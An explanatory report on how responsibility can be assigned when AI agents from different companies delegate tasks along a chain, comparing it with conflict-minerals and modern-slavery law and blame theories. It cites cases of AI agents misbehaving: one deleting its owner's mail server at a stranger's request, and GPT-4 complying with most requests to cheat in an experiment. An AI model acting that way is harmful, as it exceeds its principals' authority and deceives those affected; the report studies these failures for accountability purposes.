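# Assigning responsibility across chains of delegating AI agents: what conflict-minerals and modern-slavery rules teach

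## Chains of delegating agents and why they resemble supply chains

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions. It might search a database, fill in a form or send a payment, then use the response to choose its next step. Some agents can hand parts of their work to other agents, which can do the same, and the agents in such a chain may belong to different companies. If the final result is bad, the person who asked for it may have trouble finding out who caused it, because the mistake can lie several handovers away, at a company that person has never heard of.

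A phone maker knows its assembler, has some idea who sells parts to the assembler, and often doesn't know which mine the metal came from. Since 2010, several countries have passed laws that require companies to investigate the far end of their supply chains, or at least to report whether they have. These laws have a track record, which chains of AI agents mostly lack, so the older experience is worth studying if the two kinds of chain are alike.

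### Agents, coordinators and specialists

Unlike a chatbot that answers once and stops, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system in which the language model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, the outcome goes back into the model, and the cycle repeats. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds two abilities that matter a great deal for delegation: an agent can recruit other AI systems as assistants, and it can act directly on the outside world, including by making payments. Because the agent chooses how to reach the user's goal, the principal, meaning the person or organisation whose instruction starts the chain, asks for a result without choosing who will work on it and may never learn who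 did.

When a task is too broad for one agent, a coordinator agent splits it among specialist agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes how this should work. The coordinator would divide the task into pieces whose results somebody can check, and divide again any piece that is still too vague or too hard to check. It would then look for candidates with the right skills, enough time and an acceptable price, and set the terms: what the specialist may access, how often it reports back, and how much freedom it has. For any piece, the coordinator could also do the work itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, go to an outside agent it already trusts, or try one it has never dealt with. Existing systems, according to the paper, mostly follow simple fixed rules.

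A specialist agent that receives a task may be allowed to delegate it in turn. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish narrow orders, which an agent carries out to a strict specification, from open-ended ones, which it may break up and pass on. Finding other agents for a task can be an agent's whole job. Passing on all or part of a task that came from someone else is called subdelegation, and this is where blame becomes hard to assign. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling accounts between trading agents, gives an example from shipping. A coordinator has a mandate to book freight capacity below a certain fee. The carrier commits a port slot at a higher fee, and once it holds the slot, nobody can realistically undo the deal. *RAILS* argues that without a structured way to tie each link in the chain to the next, there is no settled answer to whether the failure should count against the agent that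 delegated the booking, the one that executed it, or one in between that rerouted the work.

Inside one company this is a manageable problem, because the company runs every agent and can change any of them. When a task passes to another company, only a contract or the terms of a shared platform govern the link. Reid and colleagues point out that a link to an unknown agent on the open web may have neither.

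### How much delegation crosses company boundaries

Two open standards provide most of the technical infrastructure for these chains. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents find one another, pass tasks and return results across company boundaries. Under A2A, a provider publishes an "agent card", a short machine-readable description of what its agent can do and how to reach it. Another company's coordinating agent can read the card and hand over a task without a human acting as intermediary.

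It is harder to say how much of this actually happens, and the answer depends on the source. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 organisations behind the standard, up from about 50 a year earlier, and reports live use in supply chains, finance and insurance. But the foundation hosts the project, and supporting a standard takes little effort. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes a more concrete case. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to hand long-running tasks to agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect, so that an assistant can start a message or a call there. One company's agent is giving work to another company's software on a very large platform, though the example described is a single handover of a small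 task.

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 valid agent cards, or about one per 116,000 domains. The true number of agents is surely higher, because the method could not detect private agents and business partners who connect their agents have little reason to advertise them. Still, if coordinators were choosing among thousands of strangers' agents in an open market, the search would have found more cards.

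Reid and colleagues also interviewed marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that coordination between agents by design was "rare". Companies had many agents but were not connecting them to each other, with coding tools the main exception. Even in the cross-company cases they list, the agents tend to deal with humans. Pactum's agents negotiate on behalf of Walmart with people who represent its suppliers. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for firms such as DHL and Ryder, mostly with human carriers.

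Letting an agent spend money is even rarer in some trades. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms restrict their agents to looking things up. But in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million payments in 30 days over x402, a protocol that lets software use digital dollars to pay for things like data access. The payments totalled $639,049, or five to six cents each, and went from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. Buying a few cents' worth of data is different from passing on a mandate, but these payments show that software can already pay a large and scattered set of sellers.

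Single handovers between companies already happen, but chains of four or five companies are still mostly a prospect. That could change quickly. If Walmart's suppliers also used an agent in their negotiations with the company, two AI agents would be negotiating with each other, which Reid and colleagues call a near-term extension of a working system.

### A payment that goes wrong

Suppose firm P wants to buy from a new supplier. It asks an assistant run by company A to check that the supplier is genuine and then pay the first invoice. A's assistant passes the vetting to a coordinator agent at company B. The coordinator splits the vetting into parts and sends the identity check to a specialist agent at company C, which asks a data agent at company D for the supplier's official record. D's agent returns an outdated record that shows a business in good standing. That business has since closed,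 and a fraudster is now trading under its name. C reports a match, B reports that the supplier has passed, A pays the invoice, and P loses 40,000 euros.

| Tier | Who | Part in the example | Rough counterpart in goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Firm P, the principal | Orders the check and the payment | Phone brand |
| 1 | Company A's assistant | Takes the order and pays | Assembler |
| 2 | Company B's coordinator | Splits up the vetting | Component maker |
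| 3 | Company C's specialist | Checks the supplier's identity | Smelter |
| 4 | Company D's data agent | Supplies the record | Mine |

A tier is an agent's distance from the principal or, for goods, a supplier's distance from the buyer. P deals with the first tier and has a contract only with A. It did not pick B, C or D and probably does not know that they exist.

Only the fraudster in this chain lied. Each agent acted on what the next one told it, and each message contained less information than the one before: a dated record became a match, and the match became a pass. No rule prevented the date, the one detail that would have saved P, from being dropped at the first step.

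The set-up is plausible. An O'Reilly article describes a shorter chain of the same kind, in which a payer asks a bookkeeping agent for a payment and that agent asks a banking agent to make it. The article's author is developing a protocol for tracking delegated permissions. Bucci and Lu observe in the draft *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that a chain can run through several organisations that each keep their own records. This would make it slow to find out afterwards what happened. *AI Identity* (2026) goes further and claims that no system now in production can identify who authorised the last action in such a chain.

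In the supply chain in the table's right-hand column, a phone brand buys from an assembler. A mine four tiers down may pay off an armed group, even though the brand has never dealt with the mine, did not choose it and may not be able to name it. In both supply chains and agent chains, the buyer has a contract only with the first tier, and the harm starts further down.

Each contract links only two adjacent tiers. Tomašev and colleagues consider a case where A delegates to B and B delegates to C. A has no contract with C, so it cannot directly check C's work or hold C liable, and has to go through B. For P to hold D liable, claims would have to pass through A, B and C in turn.

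Knowledge is split up in much the same way. Researchers who study how companies build and sell AI call this the "accountability horizon". *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which credits the idea to 2023 work by Cobbe and others, describes it as firms' limited view of the chain beyond their own contract partners. Reed and colleagues write that developers of AI products know the weak points of their models but not how customers will use them, while customers know the use but not the weak points. The payment example fits this description well. D has, or could get, the age of its record, but has no information that a 40,000-euro payment depends on it. P has full information about what is at stake but none about D.

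### Borrowing from supply-chain law

Lawmakers have dealt with this structure before, for goods. Conflict-minerals rules respond to armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo that lived partly off the sale of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which ended up in ordinary electronics. Modern-slavery laws target forced labour. Both put duties on large companies near the consumer, because legislators in Washington or London cannot easily regulate a mine or workshop abroad. The United States acted first, on minerals, with section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, and the United Kingdom followed on forced labour with its Modern Slavery Act in 2015. *Schöne neue Lieferkettenwelt* (2023), a German study of labour standards in supply chains, attributes such laws to a loss of faith in voluntary promises from the companies at the head of the chain. The laws impose two broad kinds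 of duty. A disclosure duty requires a company to report what it knows or has done about its suppliers, as in the statements under Australia's Modern Slavery Act that *Judging by the Rules* (2025) tests language models on. A due diligence duty, found in newer French and German laws, requires a company to look for harm and act on what it finds.

Research applying these laws to AI has mostly addressed how companies make it. *Thinking Upstream* (2023) treats an AI model as a product with its own supply chain and suggests that forced-labour law could protect the poorly paid workers who label training data. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) makes a similar case for the French and German laws, and adds environmental damage. Neither paper deals with what happens once finished agents start giving one another work. Other papers, including *Judging by the Rules*, use AI to check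 whether companies comply with supply-chain law.

In the literature on AI agents, Reid and colleagues come closest to making this comparison. They list due diligence on suppliers among the habits of human organisations that companies could extend to agents, but they mention it in passing, as one analogy among several. No one seems to have taken a particular duty from minerals or slavery law and worked out what it would require of A, B, C and D, so the comparison still needs to be tested.

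The comparison with supply chains could fail because chains of agents can be so short-lived. A company that buys metal parts can spend a year mapping its suppliers and expect most of them to be there at the end. A chain of agents may form for one task and be gone a few seconds later, and Reid and colleagues stress that agents' identities are transient and that errors can spread faster than people can step in. But agent chains could be easier to trace than minerals. Ore from two mines melts into one bar that carries no trace of either, whereas a digital record can keep its date and origin through any number of handovers if somebody designs the system to preserve them.

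The victims differ too. With conflict minerals, the victims live near the far end of the chain, and the phone brand loses nothing unless a law or a scandal makes it care. In the payment example the buyer is the victim, so P would pay to learn about D, while a phone brand may prefer not to know about the mine. Agents can also hurt outsiders, for instance if C's specialist leaked the personal data of the people whose identities it checks. P might then have as little reason as the phone brand to look down the chain, and legislators wrote the supply-chain laws for that kind of case.

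## What it means to be responsible for a step in the chain

When P asks who is responsible for its lost 40,000 euros, it could be asking who caused the loss, whose task it was to prevent it, who deserves blame, who has to answer for it, or who has to pay. In simple cases, the answer to all five questions is the same person, so the word "responsible" is clear enough. A driver who runs a red light and dents a parked car caused the dent, had the task of driving carefully, deserves the blame, owes the owner an explanation and has to pay for the repair. In a chain of agents, the answer to each question can be a different party.

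| Sense of "responsible" | Who it could be in the payment example |
|---|---|
| Caused the outcome | D, whose data agent returned the outdated record |
| Had the task | B, which took on the vetting of the supplier |
| Deserves blame | C, whose specialist had a dated record in hand and reported only a match |
| Has to answer for it | A, the only company with which P has a contract |
| Has to pay | An insurer, if A's service comes with a guarantee against mistaken payments |

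Each row is open to dispute. C, B and A also helped to cause the loss, and C had a task too. If there is no guarantee and A's terms exclude such losses, P may have to bear the 40,000 euro loss. An AI agent can be named in the first two rows, since D's data agent was a cause and B's coordinator had a task. Blame, explanations and payment fall to the companies and people behind the agents.

Lists like this go back at least to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who in 1968 distinguished responsibility as a role, as a cause, as a capacity and as liability. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) adapt the list to AI and warn that a remedy for one kind of missing responsibility may leave the others untouched. For example, a perfect log of the messages between the four companies would let A explain to P what happened, but it would neither prove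 that anyone should have acted differently nor get P repaid.

### The problem of many hands

In the classic statement of this difficulty, Thompson (1980) observes that many government officials contribute to a decision in many different ways, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the group as a whole. Thompson rejects both responses and argues for judging each person separately.

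Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, holds people responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it, and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The main difficulty is deciding which excuses to accept. Someone might excuse C because any other identity-checking agent would also have accepted D's record. Thompson rejects this excuse because it would equally clear any agent B might have chosen instead, leaving nobody responsible.

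Ignorance is a better excuse, but it fails when it is deliberate or negligent. A manager can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it exactly, as long as mistakes of that kind were likely. Although B had no way of knowing that this particular record was out of date, it could easily have known that business records go out of date.

Thompson concedes that the harm can still be far larger than the individual errors seem to add up to. He proposes appointing overseers in advance to find and fix weak points in how the organisation works, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the overseers neglect this job. They should be independent and well informed, but the best-informed people tend to be insiders. Thompson also admits that it is ironic to add more people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved.

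This remedy suits a single organisation, where someone has the authority to appoint an overseer, but nobody has that authority over A, B, C and D together. P can set conditions for A, and a shared platform could set some for all four, but a chain that forms for one task may not run on a shared platform.

AI agents already produce cases of this kind. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a handful of agents their own email accounts and virtual computers, then let twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. One agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone other than the owner asked it to. The paper lists five parties who might be at fault, without choosing between them: the person who asked, the agent, the owner who had not set up access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted control of its computer, and the company that trained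 the model. That case involved only one agent, and Shapira and colleagues write that responsibility is even harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's.

### The responsibility gap

The problem of many hands is that so many people played a part in an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is about machines that nobody controlled enough to deserve blame for what they do.

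Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. With ordinary machines, the instruction manual determines who has control. If you burn your house down while using a candle properly, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault because candles aren't supposed to explode. This way of assigning responsibility can fail when a machine learns while it operates. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and nobody else had control either. Society can give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or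 accept that nobody will be responsible for some harms.

C could try this defence, since perhaps nobody at C told the specialist to leave out the record's date and the model just shortened its answer. An essay on AIhub similarly argues that the usual way of finding fault assumes human actors, decisions taken in sequence and causes that people can follow, and that these assumptions all fail for agentic AI.

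One reply is that C still chose to use the agent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager who puts a car on the road, knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, can be blamed for that decision. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, saying that the lift's manufacturer might be at fault for selling it without proper warnings. C could have tested its specialist on old records before selling identity checks.

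Others doubt that the responsibility gap is new. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced harms without culprits long before machine learning, although AI's opacity makes the problem worse. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed gap is either the problem of many hands or the old question of whether groups can be responsible as groups. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) attributes the problem to how we think about responsibility, not to any technology.

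Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. His example is a lorry driver who hits a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be appalling if he said it had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he took every care and is sorry. For Kiener, someone has to answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, whether or not they were at fault. This is weaker than strict liability, under which a party has to pay even if it took every care, because a driver who shows that he was careful has met his duty to answer and escapes blame.

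On this view A, B, C and D probably all owe P an answer, and P does not have to prove that anyone was at fault before asking. That would be useful to P, but Kiener himself says that most philosophers do not recognise this form of responsibility, and he offers it as the best explanation of cases like the lorry driver's, not as a proof. The view also does not help P question D if P has never heard of D.

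The problem of many hands seems to explain the payment example better than Matthias's argument does. His argument depends on behaviour that nobody could have predicted, and there was little of that here, because outdated records and incomplete summaries are predictable. The decisions came one after another, and anyone with all the messages could trace the causes. Responsibility is hard to assign because four companies each made an ordinary mistake.

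### Counting the changes that would have mattered

Whether each party's responsibility shrinks when many are involved is partly a question of arithmetic. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* starts from the usual test for a cause, which is whether the outcome would have been different without it. The test fails when a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single vote made a difference, so the test wrongly implies that no vote was a cause of the win.

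Their solution is to allow imagined changes elsewhere. If five of the other voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and then the remaining votes would each have been decisive. The number of changes needed gives the degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the party's act becomes decisive. In the 11–0 vote k is 5, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote each scores 1/501. In a 6–5 vote every winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six majority voters scores 1. Anyone who was not a cause scores 0.

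The payment example resembles the 6–5 vote. For P to lose its money, D had to return an outdated record, C had to ignore its date, B had to pass the supplier without asking how old the evidence was, and A had to pay without checking anything itself. If any one of them could have stopped the payment by acting properly, each agent's failure was decisive without any other change, so k is 0 and each scores 1.

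If a fifth company had also failed to check, all five would score 1. The scores are not shares of a fixed total, so a company's score does not fall because three others also failed to check. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a case with the same structure, in which a forest is so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and someone drops a match.

Each company's degree of responsibility is much lower when things go well. If all four companies do their jobs and P keeps its money, each scores 1/4 for the good result, because three would have to fail before the fourth one's care became decisive. With ten companies, each would score 1/10. Each company therefore has some reason to feel that its own care hardly matters. But if they all stop taking care for that reason, each becomes fully responsible for P's loss.

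The scores are an imperfect guide to responsibility. A voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election scores 1, the same as the only voter in a 1–0 election, yet Chockler and Halpern admit that the voter in the larger election may reasonably feel less responsible. They mention a possible alternative, the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. Applied to the payment, it would give each of the four companies 1/4, and that share would shrink as the chain grew. So whether a longer chain dilutes responsibility depends on the measure. The 1/(k + 1) measure suits asking whether a party could have stopped the outcome, and the Shapley value suits asking how much of the outcome was that party's doing.

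The measure also does not account for whether anyone did something wrong. The fraudster scores 1, and so does P, because P would still have its money if it had never ordered the payment. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative courses of action, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

Finally, the scores depend on how one describes the situation. Halpern stresses that two reasonable models of the same events can give different verdicts, and he considers this an advantage because it moves the argument to what really happened. Suppose B could check C's work only by asking D for the same record again. B's check would then have caught nothing, and its score would drop from 1 to 0. This can happen with real agents. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, two agents agreed that a suspicious email was fraudulent, and they happened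 to be right. But the second opinion added nothing because both agents had relied on the same chat account, the one the sender claimed someone had taken over.

### Blame and what a party knew

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility. A party's blame is its average degree of responsibility across all the situations it considered possible before it acted, weighted by the probability of each. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of whom knows which one. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. If each thought the live bullets equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, all ten have a blame of 1/10.

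In the payment example, suppose C's specialist can see that D's record is three years old, and C knows that with records of that age there is a one in ten chance of a fraud that neither B nor A will catch. Suppose also that B sees only the word "match", and that for matches in general the chance of such a fraud is one in a thousand. C's blame is then 1/10 and B's is 1/1,000, although both have a responsibility of 1.

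Ignorance lowers blame because a party gives little or no weight to dangers it does not know about. A doctor who does not know that a drug is deadly for patients with high blood pressure has a blame of 0 when such a patient dies, even if the drug was the only cause. Under this rule alone, B would lower its blame by never asking about dates.

Chockler and Halpern therefore allow a second calculation, based on what the party *should* have known. If the danger was well documented, the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure, and the doctor's blame is high when calculated with that knowledge. If B should have asked how old the record was, its blame rises from 1/1,000 to 1/10, the same as C's. The calculation works with either state of knowledge, and somebody else, a court in their example, has to decide which one to use.

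### Duties that begin when a task changes hands

It would be better to settle who has which duty before anything goes wrong. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, propose doing this at every handover. When one agent asks another to do something, it creates a record called a commitment. The record names both agents and the result wanted, and sets out terms such as permissions, budget, timing and the test for completion. It also fixes what each side must do at each stage. Between B and C, it would work like this:

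| Stage | B, which hands over the task | C, which receives it |
|---|---|---|
| B sends the request | Must monitor it, and step in if something threatens the result | Has no duty to do the work |
| C agrees | Must keep monitoring | Must do the work and report important changes |
| B verifies the result, or the commitment validly ends | Duty ends | Duty ends |

If C declines, B's duty to monitor that request also ends. Changes to the task need a new agreement. When C passes part of the work to D, it creates a second commitment, in which C monitors D. C still owes B the identity check, even if it delegates the work. Each agent sees only the commitments it is party to, and no central coordinator watches the whole chain. If D fails, C can close that commitment and find a replacement.

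Nguyen and colleagues compared this system with ten other ways of organising teams of agents. On two benchmarks, Claw-Eval and Claw-Eval-Live, they divided the tools so that no agent could finish a task alone. On Claw-Eval, their system scored 63.0 with the small model Qwen3-4B, against 44.3 for the best competitor. With the much stronger GPT-5.4, the gap was smaller, at 72.8 against 66.5. On Claw-Eval-Live, its lead grew from 1.9 points with Qwen3-4B to 7.5 with GPT-5.4.

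They also measured how agents handled failures during Claw-Eval tasks. With GPT-5.4, agents using their system reported every failure, changed course after 99% of them, and fixed or got around the problem in 67% of those cases. One competitor, GPTSwarm, reported 95% of failures and changed course almost as often, but its changes worked only 32.5% of the time.

GPT-5.4's score on Claw-Eval fell from 72.8 to 60.4 when the system ran without the delegating agent's explicit duty to monitor, and to 50.4 when it ran without the working agent's explicit duty to fulfil. So it helped to give a duty to the delegating agent as well as to the agent doing the work.

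But these results would not carry over easily to P's problem. The experiments counted a failure only when a tool or the system around it returned an explicit error, and D's agent returned none. It sent a real record in the proper format, but the record was old. The agents in the tests also worked as a team towards a shared goal, whereas B and C are separate companies, each with an interest in doing less and blaming the other. Nguyen and colleagues write that their mechanism does not replace human accountability.

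### How much checking each party owed

If B and C had used such a commitment, its test for completion would have determined whether C kept its promise. C would have kept it if the test was "confirm that the supplier matches an official record", but broken it if the test was "confirm that the supplier matches a record from the past month", and in that case B should have noticed. The mechanism enforces whatever the two agents agree on, but it doesn't determine what they should agree on.

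The other accounts have the same gap. To apply Chockler and Halpern's, we must already know what B should have known, and to apply Kiener's, we must already know what each company had a duty to guard against. Thompson adds that what counts as negligence in a large organisation should depend partly on how much is at stake for society and on whether penalties would deter. That is sensible, but it does not settle whether B should check C's work.

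B hired C so that it would not have to check identities itself. Requiring B to repeat the whole check would defeat that purpose, but if B may accept any answer from C, A can't rely on B's "pass". Between these extremes, B could ask for the date of every record, recheck one case in fifty, or demand a fresh record whenever the payment is large (if A has told it the amount). These options take different amounts of effort and would catch different mistakes, and the theory of responsibility doesn't determine which one B should use.

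Two philosophers, Simpson and Müller, have proposed a general standard. We accept that a bridge may collapse without anyone being to blame if its builders took all reasonable precautions, and they would treat AI the same way once the risk of failure is as low as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes what is in dispute, because nobody has yet established what reasonable precautions are for AI. The standard would also leave that decision largely to engineers. They note that courts dealing with medical negligence have been moving away from relying only on doctors' opinions of good practice, partly because a profession can favour its own interests. Companies that sell agents can do the same. If B and C set the standard between themselves, they will be tempted to choose whatever checking costs them least, and P, whose money is at risk, will have no say.

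## How responsibility weakens beyond the first tier

P can press A to be careful because it pays A and can stop. It has no such leverage over B, C or D because it has no contract with them. Companies can also gain by not finding out what happens further down the chain, and agents tend to carry out any instruction that looks acceptable without asking what it is for. Even an agent that asked might find nothing wrong, because a coordinator can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

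Clothing brands have long experience of having no contract with suppliers beyond the first tier, and of finding it convenient not to know what those suppliers do. Economists have tested how people treat someone who delegates a decision, but nearly always in experiments where the decision is handed over only once.

### No contract with the second tier

In November 2012, a fire at the Tazreen Fashions factory near Dhaka killed more than 100 workers. Labels and documents in the rubble linked the factory to Walmart and Sears, according to *Hidden subcontracting in the garment industry* by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies. Both companies said they had no relationship with Tazreen and that other suppliers had sent work there without permission. When the Rana Plaza building collapsed five months later and killed 1,129 people, major brands with clothes in production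 there gave much the same answer.

A brand that denies knowing about a factory may well be telling the truth. Without a contract, it has no right to inspect the factory and often doesn't know that it exists. But the missing contract also gives the brand an excuse when the factory burns down, so it matters whether the brand could have known about the factory.

*Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021) uses unusually good data on undisclosed subcontracting, from a middleman in Asia that places clothing orders with factories and checks the goods. The middleman keeps a list of factories that have passed a building inspection, and suppliers are supposed to tell the buyer if they subcontract. Of 32,477 orders that 226 factories delivered between October 2013 and May 2014, suppliers had passed on 36.4% to unlisted factories without telling the buyer.

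Of the 226 factories, 128 never subcontracted to unlisted factories, 26 did so for every order, and 72 did so for some. The best predictor was the factory's previous order. If that had gone to an unlisted factory, the probability that the next one would too rose by 87%. Caro and colleagues think that factories subcontract when they have too much work because they are afraid to turn orders down. A price 25% below the usual level raised the probability by 9%, and a well-known brand as the buyer lowered it by 22%. Surprisingly, orders with longer deadlines were more likely to go to unlisted factories, perhaps because they tend to be for plain garments that a simple workshop can sew.

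A simple statistical model built on these clues correctly predicted more than 82% of orders that were not used to build it, but always guessing "not subcontracted" would have been right about 64% of the time. Still, the brands could have known a good deal more than they claimed to. Nearly all the orders in the data were for lesser-known North American brands, however, and a factory that is missing from the list is not necessarily dangerous.

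B could behave like these factories. If it has more vetting requests than it can handle, or A pays too little for a proper check, it can pass the work to a cheaper agent. This is easier for B than for a factory because B has no cloth to ship. A could use low prices and past subcontracting as warning signs, as the model does, but an agent that exists for only one task has no history to check.

### An incentive not to know

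The middleman got the clothing data because its staff inspected each order during production, so suppliers had to tell them where the order was. Suppliers had also done this before Rana Plaza, but the staff only started writing the locations down after the collapse.

A company might prefer not to keep such a list because having one would stop it from claiming ignorance. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, too, a party that knows less gets less blame, unless whoever applies the measure counts what the party should have known. But staying uninvolved helps the company only if others actually blame parties further down the chain.

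Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether they do. In groups of four, one player, the "dictator", could split 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the dictator and a second player and 1 each for two receivers. The dictator could also leave the choice to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split. Then one of the receivers could give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others. These are the average losses when the receivers got the unfair split:

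| Who chose the unfair split | Dictator's loss | Second player's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after the dictator delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after the dictator delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Dictators who delegated to a person avoided most of the punishment, although they could have guaranteed a fair split themselves. Delegating to a die reduced punishment less. The die was used in a separate version of the game, in which dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.64. A company might therefore escape more blame by handing a task to another company than to software, though an AI agent is not much like a die.

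The dictators seemed to understand that delegating shielded them from punishment. Only 17% delegated when receivers could not punish anyone, compared with 56% when they could. Delegating was also the most profitable option, with an expected 5.93 points against 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, receivers kept sparing dictators who delegated, and the share of dictators who did so rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

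Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility. It looks at how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair result:

player's share = rise caused by that player / total rise caused by all players

In the main version of the game, 39% of groups ended with the unfair split, which is used here as the probability before anyone moved. When dictators delegated, 40% of second players chose the unfair split. Delegating therefore raised the probability from 39% to 40%, and the second player's choice raised it to 100%. The dictator's share of the total increase is 1/61, or about 2%. Receivers actually gave the dictator about a quarter of the punishment, but across versions of the game this measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal payoffs or on intentions.

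The second player could not pass the decision on, so the experiment covers only one handover. The formula suggests that if A delegates to B, B to C and C to D, and no handover changes the odds much, D's share would be close to 100% and the other three would get almost nothing. Chockler and Halpern's count would instead give all four companies a full score for P's loss. If people judge chains of companies the way these receivers judged dictators, A, B and C could each expect little blame.

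An experiment in *Blame and Praise* (Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues, 2022) also suggests that people looking for a culprit care more about who settled an outcome than about who started it. Five voters chose one after another between a fair and an unfair split, with three votes needed to win. Recipients who could punish the voters mostly punished those who had chosen the unfair split, especially the one who cast the decisive third vote for it. On average, they did not punish the first unfair voter any more for having started it, though a few recipients did focus on that person and others hardly punished at all. Some voters also seemed to avoid casting the decisive unfair vote, leaving it to someone later. Voting differs from delegating, however, because every voter made the same kind of choice.

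Delegation also changes outcomes for the people a decision affects. In three experiments by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010, *Self-Interest through Delegation*), principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when a hired agent decided, and in many cases close to nothing. A principal can get a selfish split without asking for one, by hiring an agent who delivers it. As Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation, the principal feels less responsible because someone else decided, and the agent feels less responsible because he is only following orders. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B could use both excuses.

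Delegation does not always shift blame. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott kept the decision with one person and varied only who announced it. When a spokesperson delivered the bad news and there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more often and more heavily. So a company that makes a decision itself but has another company's agent announce it may gain nothing.

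### Instructions carried out without scrutiny

In management writing, a subordinate's "zone of indifference" is the range of orders they carry out without thinking about whether the orders are right. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to AI agents, whose zone covers any request that their safety training and their operator's instructions do not rule out. Because agents simply comply with these requests, a small misunderstanding can pass all the way down a chain from A to B to C, with each agent acting as an "unthinking router". The researchers want agents to stop and query a request that is technically allowed but doesn't quite make sense in context.

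That would help, but C's question would go to B, who may not know the answer either. With more handovers, a question has to pass through more agents to reach someone who knows what the task is for. An agent that asked about everything would also be useless.

The best evidence on how readily machines comply comes from Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. The machine's instructions could be more or less explicit:

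| How participants reported | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated most when they could get the machine to cheat without telling it how. The results were nearly the same in a second experiment, where participants could choose whether to delegate. Even participants who had to spell out every lie cheated more than those who reported for themselves, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

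They then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. By the writers' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that people asked for more of it from machines than from humans. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, GPT-4 complied with 93% of requests for full cheating and human agents with 42%, even though the humans earned a bonus for following instructions. In a game about evading tax, the figures were 61% and 26%.

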